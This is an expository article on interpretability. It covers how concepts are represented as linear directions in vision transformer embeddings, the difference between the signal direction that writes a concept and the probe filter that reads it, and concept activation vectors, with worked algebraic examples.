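# Linear concept directions and superposition in vision transformer embeddings

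## Vision transformer embeddings and the claim that concepts are directions

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a set of vectors, one for each small square of the image and a few more for the image as a whole. Programs that classify photographs, outline objects or estimate depth often reuse these vectors and add only a small component of their own. Each vector is a list of several hundred numbers, and a single number rarely has an obvious meaning. Much evidence suggests, however, that a visual concept such as "fur" or "red" corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors, and that the extent of a vector along that direction measures how present the concept is. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has a weak and a strong form, and the most common kind of evidence for it supports only a claim weaker than both.

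### How an image becomes a set of vectors

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, by then the standard architecture for language, to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. It flattens the colour values of each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a trained matrix to produce a vector of fixed length, the patch token. ("Token" comes from language processing, where the units are words or pieces of words.) The network adds a position embedding to each patch token, a trained vector specific to that place in the sequence, because otherwise nothing would indicate where the patch was in the image.

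The model then adds one more vector to the sequence, the class token, which does not correspond to any patch and starts from the same trained value for every image. In the original design, the final classifier uses only this token, so training leads the model to gather information about the whole image there.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the common "Base" size. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, several "heads" compute, for every token, a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens, and this is how information travels from one place in the image to another. The feedforward part is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the token's vector. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

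$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

Here $z$ holds the vectors of all the tokens, MLP is the feedforward network, and LN is a normalisation step that rescales each vector before the layer processes it. A token's vector at a given layer is its embedding, or activation. After twelve layers, the embedding is the starting vector plus 24 updates, but the architecture does not require each concept to have its own update or direction.

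One example is DINOv2-B with registers, a Meta model that *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail. The model turns an image into 261 tokens, each with a 768-dimensional embedding. There are 256 patch tokens (a 224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches gives a 16 by 16 grid), one class token and four register tokens. At every layer, the model represents one image with about 200,000 numbers.

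Register tokens are a later addition to vision transformers. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported that around 2% of the patch tokens in large vision transformers were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens sat mostly on uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. In the 40-layer version of DINOv2, they separated from the others around layer 15, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest DINOv2 models had them, though models trained in other ways had them at Base size too. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was using the tokens of uninformative patches as working space for information about the whole image. They therefore added a few trained tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and are discarded at the output. One register was enough to eliminate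 the oversized patch tokens, but they kept four.

Later work disputes the need for trained registers more than the existence of oversized tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these tokens to particular neurons and mimics registers by editing their activations, without retraining. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares architectures and counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers, whereas Darcet and colleagues chose a fixed norm cutoff by hand for DINOv2. The 2% rule finds outliers in every model by construction, so whether they are the same phenomenon can be judged only from their properties.

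A concept direction found in one type of token may be missing from another. Fel and colleagues analyzed the embeddings of DINOv2-B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each embedding from a few directions in a large learned set. Hundreds of those directions were active only on register tokens, and the ones they inspected tracked properties of the whole scene, such as illumination, motion blur or artistic style. Exactly one direction was active only on the class token, and it was active there for every image, so it seems to identify the token rather than represent a visual concept.

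What the vectors encode also depends on training, and three types of training recur in this literature. Supervised training teaches the network to predict labels that people have given to images. Self-supervised training needs no labels. In DINO, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on other views of the same image, and DINOv2 adds the task of predicting hidden patches. Image-text training uses captions. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs do not. SigLIP has the same aim, but its loss function scores every image-caption pair separately. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes both CLIP and DINO.

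### Inner products, angles and probes

The inner product of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, $\langle u, v\rangle = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d$. If $v$ has length one, the inner product is how far $u$ extends in the direction of $v$. For example, it is 3 for $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

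Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. This matters for reading concepts because moving an embedding along a direction orthogonal to $v$ leaves its inner product with $v$ unchanged. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions that are all orthogonal to one another. A larger set must include some pairs that are not orthogonal, and its coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two different directions in it. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other have a coherence of 1/2. Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more directions at low coherence. Fel and colleagues ran an optimiser for six hours to spread 32,000 directions as evenly as possible in 768 dimensions and reached a coherence of 0.066, which means that even the closest pair was about 86 degrees apart.

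A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on frozen embeddings to predict a concept. For a yes-or-no concept, it computes $\langle w, a\rangle + b$ from the embedding $a$ and predicts "present" when the result is positive. Training adjusts only the vector $w$ and the number $b$. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers inserted at many places. In ResNet-50, an image network with an older, convolutional design, their probes for the ImageNet object classes had an error of 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, with an almost unbroken decline in between.

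Alain and Bengio explain that decline in probe error by arguing that probes measure how convenient the format of the information is. Later layers cannot contain more information about the class than earlier ones, because each layer computes its output from the layer before, but they can present it in a form that is easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the danger in time to escape.

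Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what information the oversized patch tokens contained. The probes predicted position correctly for 41.7% of ordinary patch tokens and 22.8% of oversized ones. The researchers also trained a classifier on a single patch token per image. In classifying aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary tokens and 79.1% with oversized ones, compared with 87.3% for the class token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, with 65.8% for ordinary tokens and 69.0% for oversized ones, but the oversized tokens did better on all fourteen datasets. This fits the idea that they carry information about the whole image at the expense of information about their own patch.

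A probe can score well even on an untrained network, so showing that training produced a concept requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one. When Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network whose weights were still random, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers.

### From neurons to directions

Researchers were looking for concept directions before vision transformers existed. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported linear structure in word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen". Alain and Bengio then used probes to show that object classes become easier to read linearly in the deeper layers of image networks. Meanwhile, researchers trying to explain such networks had little success matching concepts to single neurons (single entries of the vector), because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning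 they respond to several unrelated things. Fel and colleagues add two objections of principle. The axes that the neurons define are an arbitrary choice, and one concept per neuron would cap the number of concepts at the number of neurons. Neither objection applies to directions, because a direction can run across all the neurons at once. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues gave the first theory of concepts as directions, which includes superposition, the storage of more recoverable features than there are dimensions.

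### The weak and the strong form

The weak form of the hypothesis is a statement about how concepts make up an embedding. It holds that

$$a = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_c d_c,$$

where $a$ is the embedding, each $d_i$ is the direction of one concept, and $z_i$ is how present that concept is. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this equation as their definition of linear representation. They write about language models, but the algebra does not depend on whether the input is text or an image.

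The equation alone is nearly trivial, because any vector with 768 entries is a weighted sum of 768 suitable directions, whatever the network does. It becomes a substantive claim when the values $z_i$ must be properties of the input, fixed without reference to the model, a requirement that Garg and colleagues make explicit. How furry a patch is, for example, does not depend on DINOv2. With this requirement the equation can fail, since it implies that adding the same amount of fur shifts the embedding by the same vector in every image, whether the animal is a fox or a rabbit and whatever else is in view.

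Fel and colleagues state the strong form. They write the directions as the rows of a dictionary $D$, each of length one, so that $a = zD$, and they add three conditions:

- The dictionary is overcomplete, with many more directions than dimensions ($c \gg d$).
- Its directions are nearly orthogonal, with a coherence $\mu(D)$ of at most some small $\varepsilon$.
- The weights are sparse: at most $k$ of them differ from zero for any one embedding, and $k$ is much smaller than $c$.

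For DINOv2-B they chose 32,000 directions, or about 42 per dimension, and allowed eight to be active per token. These figures are settings of their method, not measurements of the network. The definition doesn't fix $\varepsilon$ or $k$, so a model can satisfy the strong form to varying degrees.

The strong form is appealing for two reasons, but neither shows that trained networks are built this way, and Fel and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a working baseline that their own results partly contradict. The first reason is that it would explain how a 768-dimensional embedding could store more than 768 visual concepts, and there are surely more than that worth storing. The concepts would interfere little with one another if their directions overlapped only slightly and few were active at a time. Fel and colleagues compare this arrangement to the pores on a pollen grain, which spread out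 over its surface as if they repelled one another. The second reason is that researchers could find concepts without knowing in advance what they are, by searching for a dictionary with the right properties.

### What a successful probe establishes

Suppose a probe reads "fur" from the embeddings of DINOv2-B with near-perfect accuracy. This is not evidence for the three extra conditions of the strong form. The probe could work this well whether the network stores ten concepts or ten million, and whether few or many of them are active alongside fur. Nor does its accuracy show that the fur direction is nearly orthogonal to the other concept directions, because the probe's vector can be orthogonal to another concept's direction even when the fur direction overlaps with it.

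The probe result is compatible with the weak form of the claim but gives it no further support. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, the equation above, from what they call linear accessibility, which means that for each concept there is a vector whose inner product with the embedding is close to $z_i$. A probe tests accessibility, and neither property implies the other.

A toy network with two dimensions could encode the size $s$ of an object as $(s, s^2)$. The dot product of this embedding with $(1, 0)$ gives the size exactly. But increasing $s$ from 0 to 1 moves the embedding by $(1, 1)$, while increasing it from 1 to 2 moves it by $(1, 3)$, so no single direction represents an increase in size. Treating $s^2$ as a separate concept would make the equation hold, but that amounts to choosing the concepts to fit the embedding.

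The three directions in a plane from before are enough to produce the reverse failure. If the embedding is an exact weighted sum of them, the weak form holds without error. But the three vectors add up to zero, so any vector orthogonal to the second and third is also orthogonal to the first. No inner product can therefore depend on the first concept without also depending on at least one of the other two. If only one concept is present at a time, the embedding still determines which one it is and how strong it is, but recovering this takes a nonlinear rule.

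A successful probe therefore shows that the concept can be read linearly from the embedding, on images like those in the test. Supporting the weak form also requires knowing how the embedding moves when only the concept changes in the image.

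## The direction that writes a concept and the filter that reads it

If the fur in an image increases and nothing else changes, the embedding moves along a vector called the signal direction of fur. A linear probe for fur uses another vector, called the filter. The two vectors generally point in different directions because the filter must not respond to anything else that varies in the embedding. As a result, the filter can be nearly perpendicular to the signal direction.

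The distinction comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013; published in NeuroImage in 2014) explained that a classifier trained on recordings from many places in the brain can give a large weight to a place that contains no trace of the mental process under study. Researchers had taken large weights as evidence that a place was involved in the process. A surgeon who relied on the weights might cut in the wrong place. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) applied the same argument to image networks in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*.

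### One signal and one distractor

The simplest version of the model has two terms:

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, $s$ is the concept's signal direction, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the concept is present. The vector $d$ is the direction of a distractor, and $\beta$ is its amount. A distractor is any variation other than the concept, so it can be a second concept, such as grass behind the animal, or something unnamed. The equation is the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis with only two directions.

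A filter $w$ turns the embedding into the number

$$\langle w, x\rangle = \alpha\langle w, s\rangle + \beta\langle w, d\rangle.$$

This equals $\alpha$ for every combination of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exactly when $\langle w, s\rangle = 1$ and $\langle w, d\rangle = 0$. In two dimensions, the second condition restricts the filter to the line perpendicular to $d$. The signal direction $s$ only determines the filter's length and which way it points along that line. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weight vector, so the weights alone cannot be used to tell which part of the input produced the output.

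Their example has $s = (1, 0)$ and $d = (1, 1)$. For a filter $(w_1, w_2)$, the condition on $s$ gives $w_1 = 1$ and the condition on $d$ gives $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so the filter is $(1, -1)$. The cosine between it and $s$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, which corresponds to 45 degrees. Now let $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 3$. The embedding is

$$x = 2\,(1, 0) + 3\,(1, 1) = (5, 3).$$

The filter returns $5 - 3 = 2$, the correct value. Using $s$ itself as the filter returns 5, which is the 2 units of concept plus the 3 units of distractor.

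The first entry of the embedding contains the concept plus the distractor, and the second contains only the distractor, so subtracting the second from the first leaves the concept. Haufe and colleagues describe the same situation with two sensors, where the first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and the second records only the heartbeat. The filter that recovers the brain signal gives both sensors equally large weights, although the second records no brain signal.

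In this example, the line the filter lies on depends only on the distractor $d$. If the signal direction $s$ turns to $(1, 0.5)$, the filter becomes $(2, -2)$, which is longer but lies on the same line. If the distractor turns to $(1, -1)$ instead, the filter has to become $(1, 1)$, and the old one would return $\alpha + 2\beta$. A probe trained on one collection of images can therefore fail on another where different things vary, even though the network and the signal direction are the same.

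### Estimating the signal direction

In a trained network nobody knows $s$ in advance. Given the value of $\alpha$ for each of many images, however, one can look for the vector $p$ for which $\alpha p$ best predicts the embedding, in the sense of least squares and after subtracting the means. This is a separate simple regression for each entry of the embedding, and the solution is the pattern:

$$p = \frac{\text{cov}(x, \alpha)}{\text{var}(\alpha)}$$

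Substituting $x = \alpha s + \beta d$ gives

$$p = s + \frac{\text{cov}(\alpha, \beta)}{\text{var}(\alpha)}\, d.$$

If the concept and the distractor are uncorrelated across the images, the second term is zero and the pattern is the signal direction. This holds for any $d$, however strongly the distractor varies. Noise that is independent of $\alpha$ also averages out, though it raises the number of images needed.

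For a concept with yes-or-no labels, the pattern is easy to compute. Let $\alpha$ be 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, let $q$ be the share of images with it, and let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean embeddings of the two groups. The overall mean is $q\mu_+ + (1-q)\mu_-$, so

$$\text{cov}(x, \alpha) = q\mu_+ - q\,\bigl(q\mu_+ + (1-q)\mu_-\bigr) = q(1-q)(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The variance of $\alpha$ is also $q(1-q)$, so the pattern is exactly $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. With labels of 1 and −1, the pattern is half as long and has the same direction.

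Haufe and colleagues also proved that any linear filter can be converted into a pattern. For a single filter the conversion is

$$p = \frac{\Sigma w}{\text{var}(\langle w, x\rangle)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the table of the variances of all entries and the covariances between them. In the worked example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1,

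$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter's output has variance 1, so the conversion turns $(1, -1)$ back into $s$. The conversion gives the pattern for whatever the filter extracts, so if a poor filter extracts a mixture of fur and grass, the result is the pattern for that mixture.

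Haufe and colleagues tested the method on simulated recordings from 64 sensors in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, one distractor 60% and random noise 30%. Across 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, the patterns correlated with the true signal direction at 0.96 to 0.99. The classifiers' weights reached 0.44 without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and 0.65 or 0.76 with the two common penalties. All the filters had large weights in a corner of the grid where only the distractor was present. These weights were so stable across the datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

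They also used a physical check on real recordings, where nobody knows the true direction. The electrical field of a small source in the brain has a predictable shape at the scalp. They fitted one such source to each of the five strongest rhythms in recordings from a resting person. The fitted fields correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56.

Kindermans and colleagues looked for the same gap in VGG-16, a convolutional image network. Each neuron computes the inner product of its input with a weight vector, so the weight vector is a filter for the neuron's output. The researchers estimated the part of the input that carried this output, either along the weight vector or along the pattern, and subtracted it. They then measured how well a linear readout could still predict the output from the remainder, with a worse prediction indicating a better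 estimate. In the first layer, the weight vectors removed some of the information, but in the higher layers they did hardly better than random directions. The patterns removed much more. Part of this advantage is expected, because Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns from the same criterion. The poor result for the weights is more informative, because it suggests that much of what the weights do is cancel distractors.

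In a different test, Kindermans and colleagues used each method to rank the regions of an image by importance, then blanked them out in that order and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its prediction fell. Rankings based on the plain pattern did worse than rankings based on the weights. The best rankings used two patterns per neuron, one for positive outputs and one for negative. A single direction per neuron was apparently too simple, because the network treats positive and negative outputs differently.

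### When the filter and the pattern are parallel

The least-squares filter minimises the average of $(\langle w, x\rangle - \alpha)^2$, again with the means subtracted. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Sigma w = \text{cov}(x, \alpha)$, and therefore

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\text{cov}(x, \alpha) = \text{var}(\alpha)\,\Sigma^{-1}p.$$

The filter is proportional to the inverse covariance times the pattern. This multiplication shrinks the pattern's components along directions in which the embeddings vary a lot, relative to those along directions in which they vary little, which turns the filter away from strong distractors. In the example, $\Sigma^{-1}$ has rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and multiplying it by $p = (1, 0)$ gives $(1, -1)$, the filter found before.

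For a yes-or-no concept, part of the overall covariance is simply the gap between the two groups. Separating this part leaves the covariance within the classes, $\Sigma_W$, which measures how embeddings vary among images with the same label:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_W + q(1-q)\,pp^\top$$

The last term turns any vector into a multiple of $p$. Using $\Sigma_W$ instead of $\Sigma$ therefore changes the length of the filter but not its direction, so $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma_W^{-1}p$. The filter is parallel to the pattern $p$ exactly when $p$ is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$. This means that, among images with the same label, variation along the pattern is uncorrelated with all variation at right angles to it.

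Kindermans and colleagues mention two cases that meet this condition. In one, the noise is equally strong in all directions and there is no other distractor. In the other, all distractors are orthogonal to the signal. Haufe and colleagues instead require the individual entries of the data to be uncorrelated, which is not quite right for a single filter. Two entries that both have variance 2 and a covariance of 1 are correlated, yet a pattern of $(1, 1)$ is an eigenvector of their covariance matrix and the filter is parallel to it. If the entries are uncorrelated but have different variances, a pattern of $(1, 1)$ and its filter point in different directions.

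In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the best filter points in a very different direction from the pattern. The two classes have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so the pattern lies along the first axis and the second entry has the same mean in both classes. Within each class, the entries have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best filter is proportional to $(1, 2)$, about 63 degrees from the pattern. It gives twice as much weight to the second entry, which by itself contains no information about the class. The first entry alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, while the filter's output has a correlation of 0.92.

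Noise pulls the filter back towards the signal direction. Suppose that both entries in the worked example also contain independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares filter is then proportional to

$$\left(1,\; -\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right).$$

Without noise this is $(1, -1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ it is $(1, -0.5)$, about 27 degrees from $s$, and with very strong noise it approaches $s$. Subtracting the whole second entry would cancel the distractor but also add that entry's noise, so the filter with the smallest error lets some of the distractor through. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the filter, adds a constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which has the same effect on the filter as noise of that variance. The angle between a trained probe and the signal direction therefore depends partly on the ridge penalty the researcher chose.

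### When the concept and the distractor occur together

The formula for the pattern also shows where it fails. Suppose that furry animals tend to stand on grass, so that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have a correlation of 0.5, and that their variances are equal. The pattern becomes

$$p = (1, 0) + 0.5\,(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5),$$

which is about 18 degrees from the signal direction. Collecting more photographs of the same kind does not help, because the error comes from the correlation and not from a shortage of data. The noiseless filter is still $(1, -1)$. The first entry minus the second equals $\alpha$ in every single image, however often fur and grass occur together.

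The filter loses this immunity once there is noise. The table below gives results for the worked example when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both have variance 1.

| Noise variance | Correlation of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | Pattern | Least-squares filter | Filter output, apart from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | $\alpha$ |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.40, −0.20) | $0.40\alpha + 0.20\beta$ |
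| 0 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) | $\alpha$ |
| 1 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.39, −0.04) | $0.39\alpha + 0.35\beta$ |

With both noise and correlation, the filter responds almost as strongly to grass as to fur. No linear rule can better estimate how much fur an image of this kind contains, because grass is evidence of fur in these images. The filter would do badly on images where fur appears without grass, such as a fox in the snow.

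Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that neither patterns nor filters can separate correlated processes. They consider this less serious for patterns, which highlight only places that have some statistical relation to the process. That may be enough for a map of the brain, but a direction meant to represent only fur should not contain grass. One remedy is to choose images in which fur and grass are uncorrelated. When $\beta$ is also known, regressing the embedding on both values at once separates the two directions. For features that a classifier uses as a shortcut to one class, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends a version of the first remedy, in which all the images used to estimate the direction, with and without the feature, come from the same class. This keeps the direction from picking up what distinguishes the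 classes.

### Concept activation vectors

In image networks, the most common concept directions are concept activation vectors (CAVs), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. They collected embeddings of images with and without a concept, trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and used the vector perpendicular to its decision boundary as the concept's direction. This original type of CAV is therefore a filter. Later researchers also used the difference between the group means, which is a pattern. *Concept activation vectors* (2025), a mathematical comparison of the methods, points out that this version can also serve as a classifier, since one can always choose the best threshold along a given direction. The two kinds of CAV differ in how researchers estimate them, but either can be used to read a concept or to represent how the embedding moves.

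CAVs are often trained on small datasets, which makes the filter version fragile. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes on ResNet50 embeddings for 148 kinds of object, each with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. The embeddings had far more dimensions than there were images, so the training images for every concept could be separated perfectly. Many different vectors can do this, and which one training finds depends on the optimisation algorithm.

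They then trained a second probe for each concept without using any images of the concept. For "horse", the positive examples were 50 images without a horse that the first probe had misclassified as horse images. On new, correctly labeled images, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the concept rather than the concept itself. The way the images were chosen weakens this inference somewhat, because they all lay on the positive side of the first probe. A probe trained on them would point partly the same way even if the first probe's errors were random. But the experiment shows that a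 probe can be fairly accurate without being trained on any images of its concept.

### Comparing filter and pattern CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two kinds of CAV in networks where they could measure the direction that the CAV was supposed to match. They did this by producing pairs of images that differed only in the concept and subtracting one embedding from the other. The experiment used three datasets:

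- ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. The researchers added a printed timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images.
- Pediatric Bone Age, a collection of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands. They brightened 20% of the images in one of the five age groups.
- FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds. They built ten classes, each defined by a single part such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose all the other parts at random. To remove the concept from an image they replaced the defining part with a random one.

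They trained three convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0) on each dataset and computed CAVs at many layers. The pattern CAV was the difference of means, and the filter CAVs came from four types of linear classifier. The most common of these for CAVs is the support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two groups.

Pahde and colleagues measured alignment as the average cosine between a CAV and the differences within the pairs. In VGG16, the pattern CAV was better aligned than the support vector machine's filter at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. They measured separability as how often an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it. The filter did better on this measure, as expected of a vector trained to separate the groups. The other two networks and the other classifiers showed the same trends.

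Part of the difference in alignment came from the scale of the individual entries. Suppose the first entry of the two-dimensional embedding is ten times as large, so that $s = (10, 0)$ and $d = (10, 1)$. The exact filter is then $(0.1, -1)$, about 84 degrees from $s$ instead of 45. Pahde and colleagues prove more generally that, in logistic regression without a penalty, multiplying an entry by a factor divides its weight by that factor, while the pattern's entry scales with the data. Rescaling the entries before training improved the filters' alignment in their experiments, but the pattern was still better aligned.

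The comparison partly favours the pattern by design. If two groups of images differ only in the concept, the difference of their means is the average of the differences that define the correct direction. Still, the result shows that filters in trained networks diverge from the signal direction, and that the pattern comes closer to it even when estimated from ordinary samples of images. The result is weaker evidence about concepts that always occur with others, because the researchers inserted these concepts themselves. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concept directions to future work.

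The choice between the filter and pattern CAVs matters when testing whether a network's prediction depends on a concept, which was Kim and colleagues' purpose. Their method, TCAV, computes the inner product of the prediction's gradient with the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of images with the concept for which this product is positive, so 0.5 means no consistent influence. Pahde and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional classifier that computes $x_1 - x_2$ and a concept with signal direction $(1, 1)$. Moving along $(1, 1)$ changes both entries equally, so the classifier is insensitive to the concept. The pattern CAV showed no sensitivity for every distractor they tried. With the filter CAV, the measured sensitivity varied with the angle of the distractor, even though the classifier stayed the same.

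They found a similar problem in the FunnyBirds networks, which have to rely on the defining part because nothing else identifies the class. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern CAVs gave the most extreme possible scores, while the filter CAVs understated this dependence. For ResNet18, all methods gave the most extreme score. Pahde and colleagues still consider the filter better for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

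All the networks in this comparison were convolutional, as were those examined by Kindermans and colleagues and by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. The algebra also applies to vision transformers, since it involves only the means and covariances of the embeddings. But how far a filter for fur diverges from the signal direction in DINOv2 depends on which distractors vary in that model's embeddings and how strongly they overlap with fur.

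## When a filter can isolate one concept

A real embedding combines many concepts with much unnamed variation. A filter can still read one concept exactly, as long as no weighted sum of the other directions equals that concept's signal direction. The directions do not need to be orthogonal, but the more they overlap, the noisier the reading becomes and the harder it is to remove or add the concept without changing something else.

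### The condition for an exact filter

With many concepts and distractors, the model becomes

$$x = S\alpha + D\beta + c.$$

The columns of the matrix $S$ are the signal directions $s_1, \dots, s_m$, and the entries of $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m)$ measure how strongly each concept is present. The columns $d_1, \dots, d_n$ of $D$ are the directions of the remaining distractors, and the entries of $\beta$ are their amounts. The vector $c$ is the same for every image.

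An exact filter for concept $i$ is a vector $w$ whose inner product with the embedding equals $\alpha_i$, up to a fixed constant, for all values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Written out, the inner product is

$$\langle w, x\rangle = \sum_j \alpha_j \langle w, s_j\rangle + \sum_k \beta_k \langle w, d_k\rangle + \langle w, c\rangle.$$

Since each amount can vary independently, $w$ is exact only if $\langle w, s_i\rangle = 1$ and $w$ is orthogonal to every other signal and every distractor. The last term is constant, so the probe's bias can subtract it.

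Let $U$ be the span of all the other signals and distractors, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. An exact filter for concept $i$ exists if and only if $s_i$ lies outside $U$. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose $s_i$ lies in $U$. It is then a weighted sum of vectors to which an exact filter must be orthogonal, so $\langle w, s_i\rangle = 0$. An exact filter needs this to be 1, so there is none.
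- Suppose $s_i$ lies outside $U$. Let $u$ be the point of $U$ closest to $s_i$, and let $r = s_i - u$. The remainder $r$ is orthogonal to everything in $U$, and it is not zero. Take $w = r/\|r\|^2$. This vector is orthogonal to all the other directions, and $\langle w, s_i\rangle = (\langle r, u\rangle + \langle r, r\rangle)/\|r\|^2 = 1$.

The filter is therefore a rescaled copy of the part of the signal direction that is orthogonal to all the other directions. In the example with $s = (1, 0)$ and $d = (1, 1)$, the point on the line through $d$ closest to $s$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which leaves a remainder of $(0.5, -0.5)$. Dividing the remainder by its squared length, 0.5, gives the filter $(1, -1)$. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane fail the test because they add up to zero, so each is the negative sum of the other two and leaves no remainder.

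The condition does not require signals to be orthogonal. Orthogonality matters for the shortcut of using the signal direction as its own filter. The inner product of $x$ with $s_i/\|s_i\|^2$ contains $\alpha_i$ plus a contribution from every other signal that overlaps with $s_i$, so it recovers $\alpha_i$ exactly only if $s_i$ is orthogonal to all the others.

The condition also assumes that the amounts vary freely. If every image in a collection had exactly as much grass as fur, all embeddings would lie along $s + d = (2, 1)$, and $(0.5, 0)$ would recover the amount of fur exactly without isolating fur from grass. If $D$ includes every small fluctuation in the embedding, those fluctuations probably span all 768 dimensions of a model such as DINOv2-B, and then no concept has an exact filter. It is more useful to keep only the strong, structured distractors in $D$ and treat the rest as noise.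 Even then, exact filters for all the concepts at once require linearly independent signal directions, so there can be no more concepts than dimensions.

### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Researchers use the word "orthogonal" for three properties that are easy to confuse:

- The signal and distractor directions are at a right angle, $\langle s, d\rangle = 0$. This is a fact about how the network writes concepts.
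- The filter is at a right angle to the distractor, $\langle w, d\rangle = 0$. This is a fact about a probe.
- The amounts are uncorrelated, $\text{cov}(\alpha, \beta) = 0$. This is a fact about a collection of images.

Any one of them can hold while the other two fail. In the table, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have variance 1, and each filter is the least-squares filter.

| Directions | Noise variance | Correlation of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | Filter | The only property that holds |
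|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = (1, 0)$, $d = (0, 1)$ | 1 | 0.5 | (0.47, 0.13) | $\langle s, d\rangle = 0$ |
| $s = (1, 0)$, $d = (1, 1)$ | 0 | 0.5 | (1, −1) | $\langle w, d\rangle = 0$ |
| $s = (1, 0)$, $d = (1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | (0.40, −0.20) | $\text{cov}(\alpha, \beta) = 0$ |

When $d = (0, 1)$, the fur and grass directions are orthogonal, but noise and correlation together again make the trained filter respond to grass. A fur probe that responds to grass therefore doesn't prove that the two directions overlap. Similarly, a small cosine between two probes' vectors doesn't show that the signal directions are nearly orthogonal, because the probes' vectors are filters, not signal directions.

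### The price of overlap

Suppose that every entry of the embedding also contains independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. This noise is isotropic (equally strong in all directions), so even a well-chosen filter cannot cancel it, as Kindermans and colleagues point out. Only averaging over several measurements would help. The noise in the output of a filter $w$ has variance $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$, so a filter with a larger norm gives a noisier reading.

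For two signal directions of length one with cosine $\rho$, the remainder is $r = s_1 - \rho s_2$, and its squared length is $1 - \rho^2$. The shortest exact filter for the first concept therefore has

$$\|w\|^2 = \frac{1}{\|r\|^2} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

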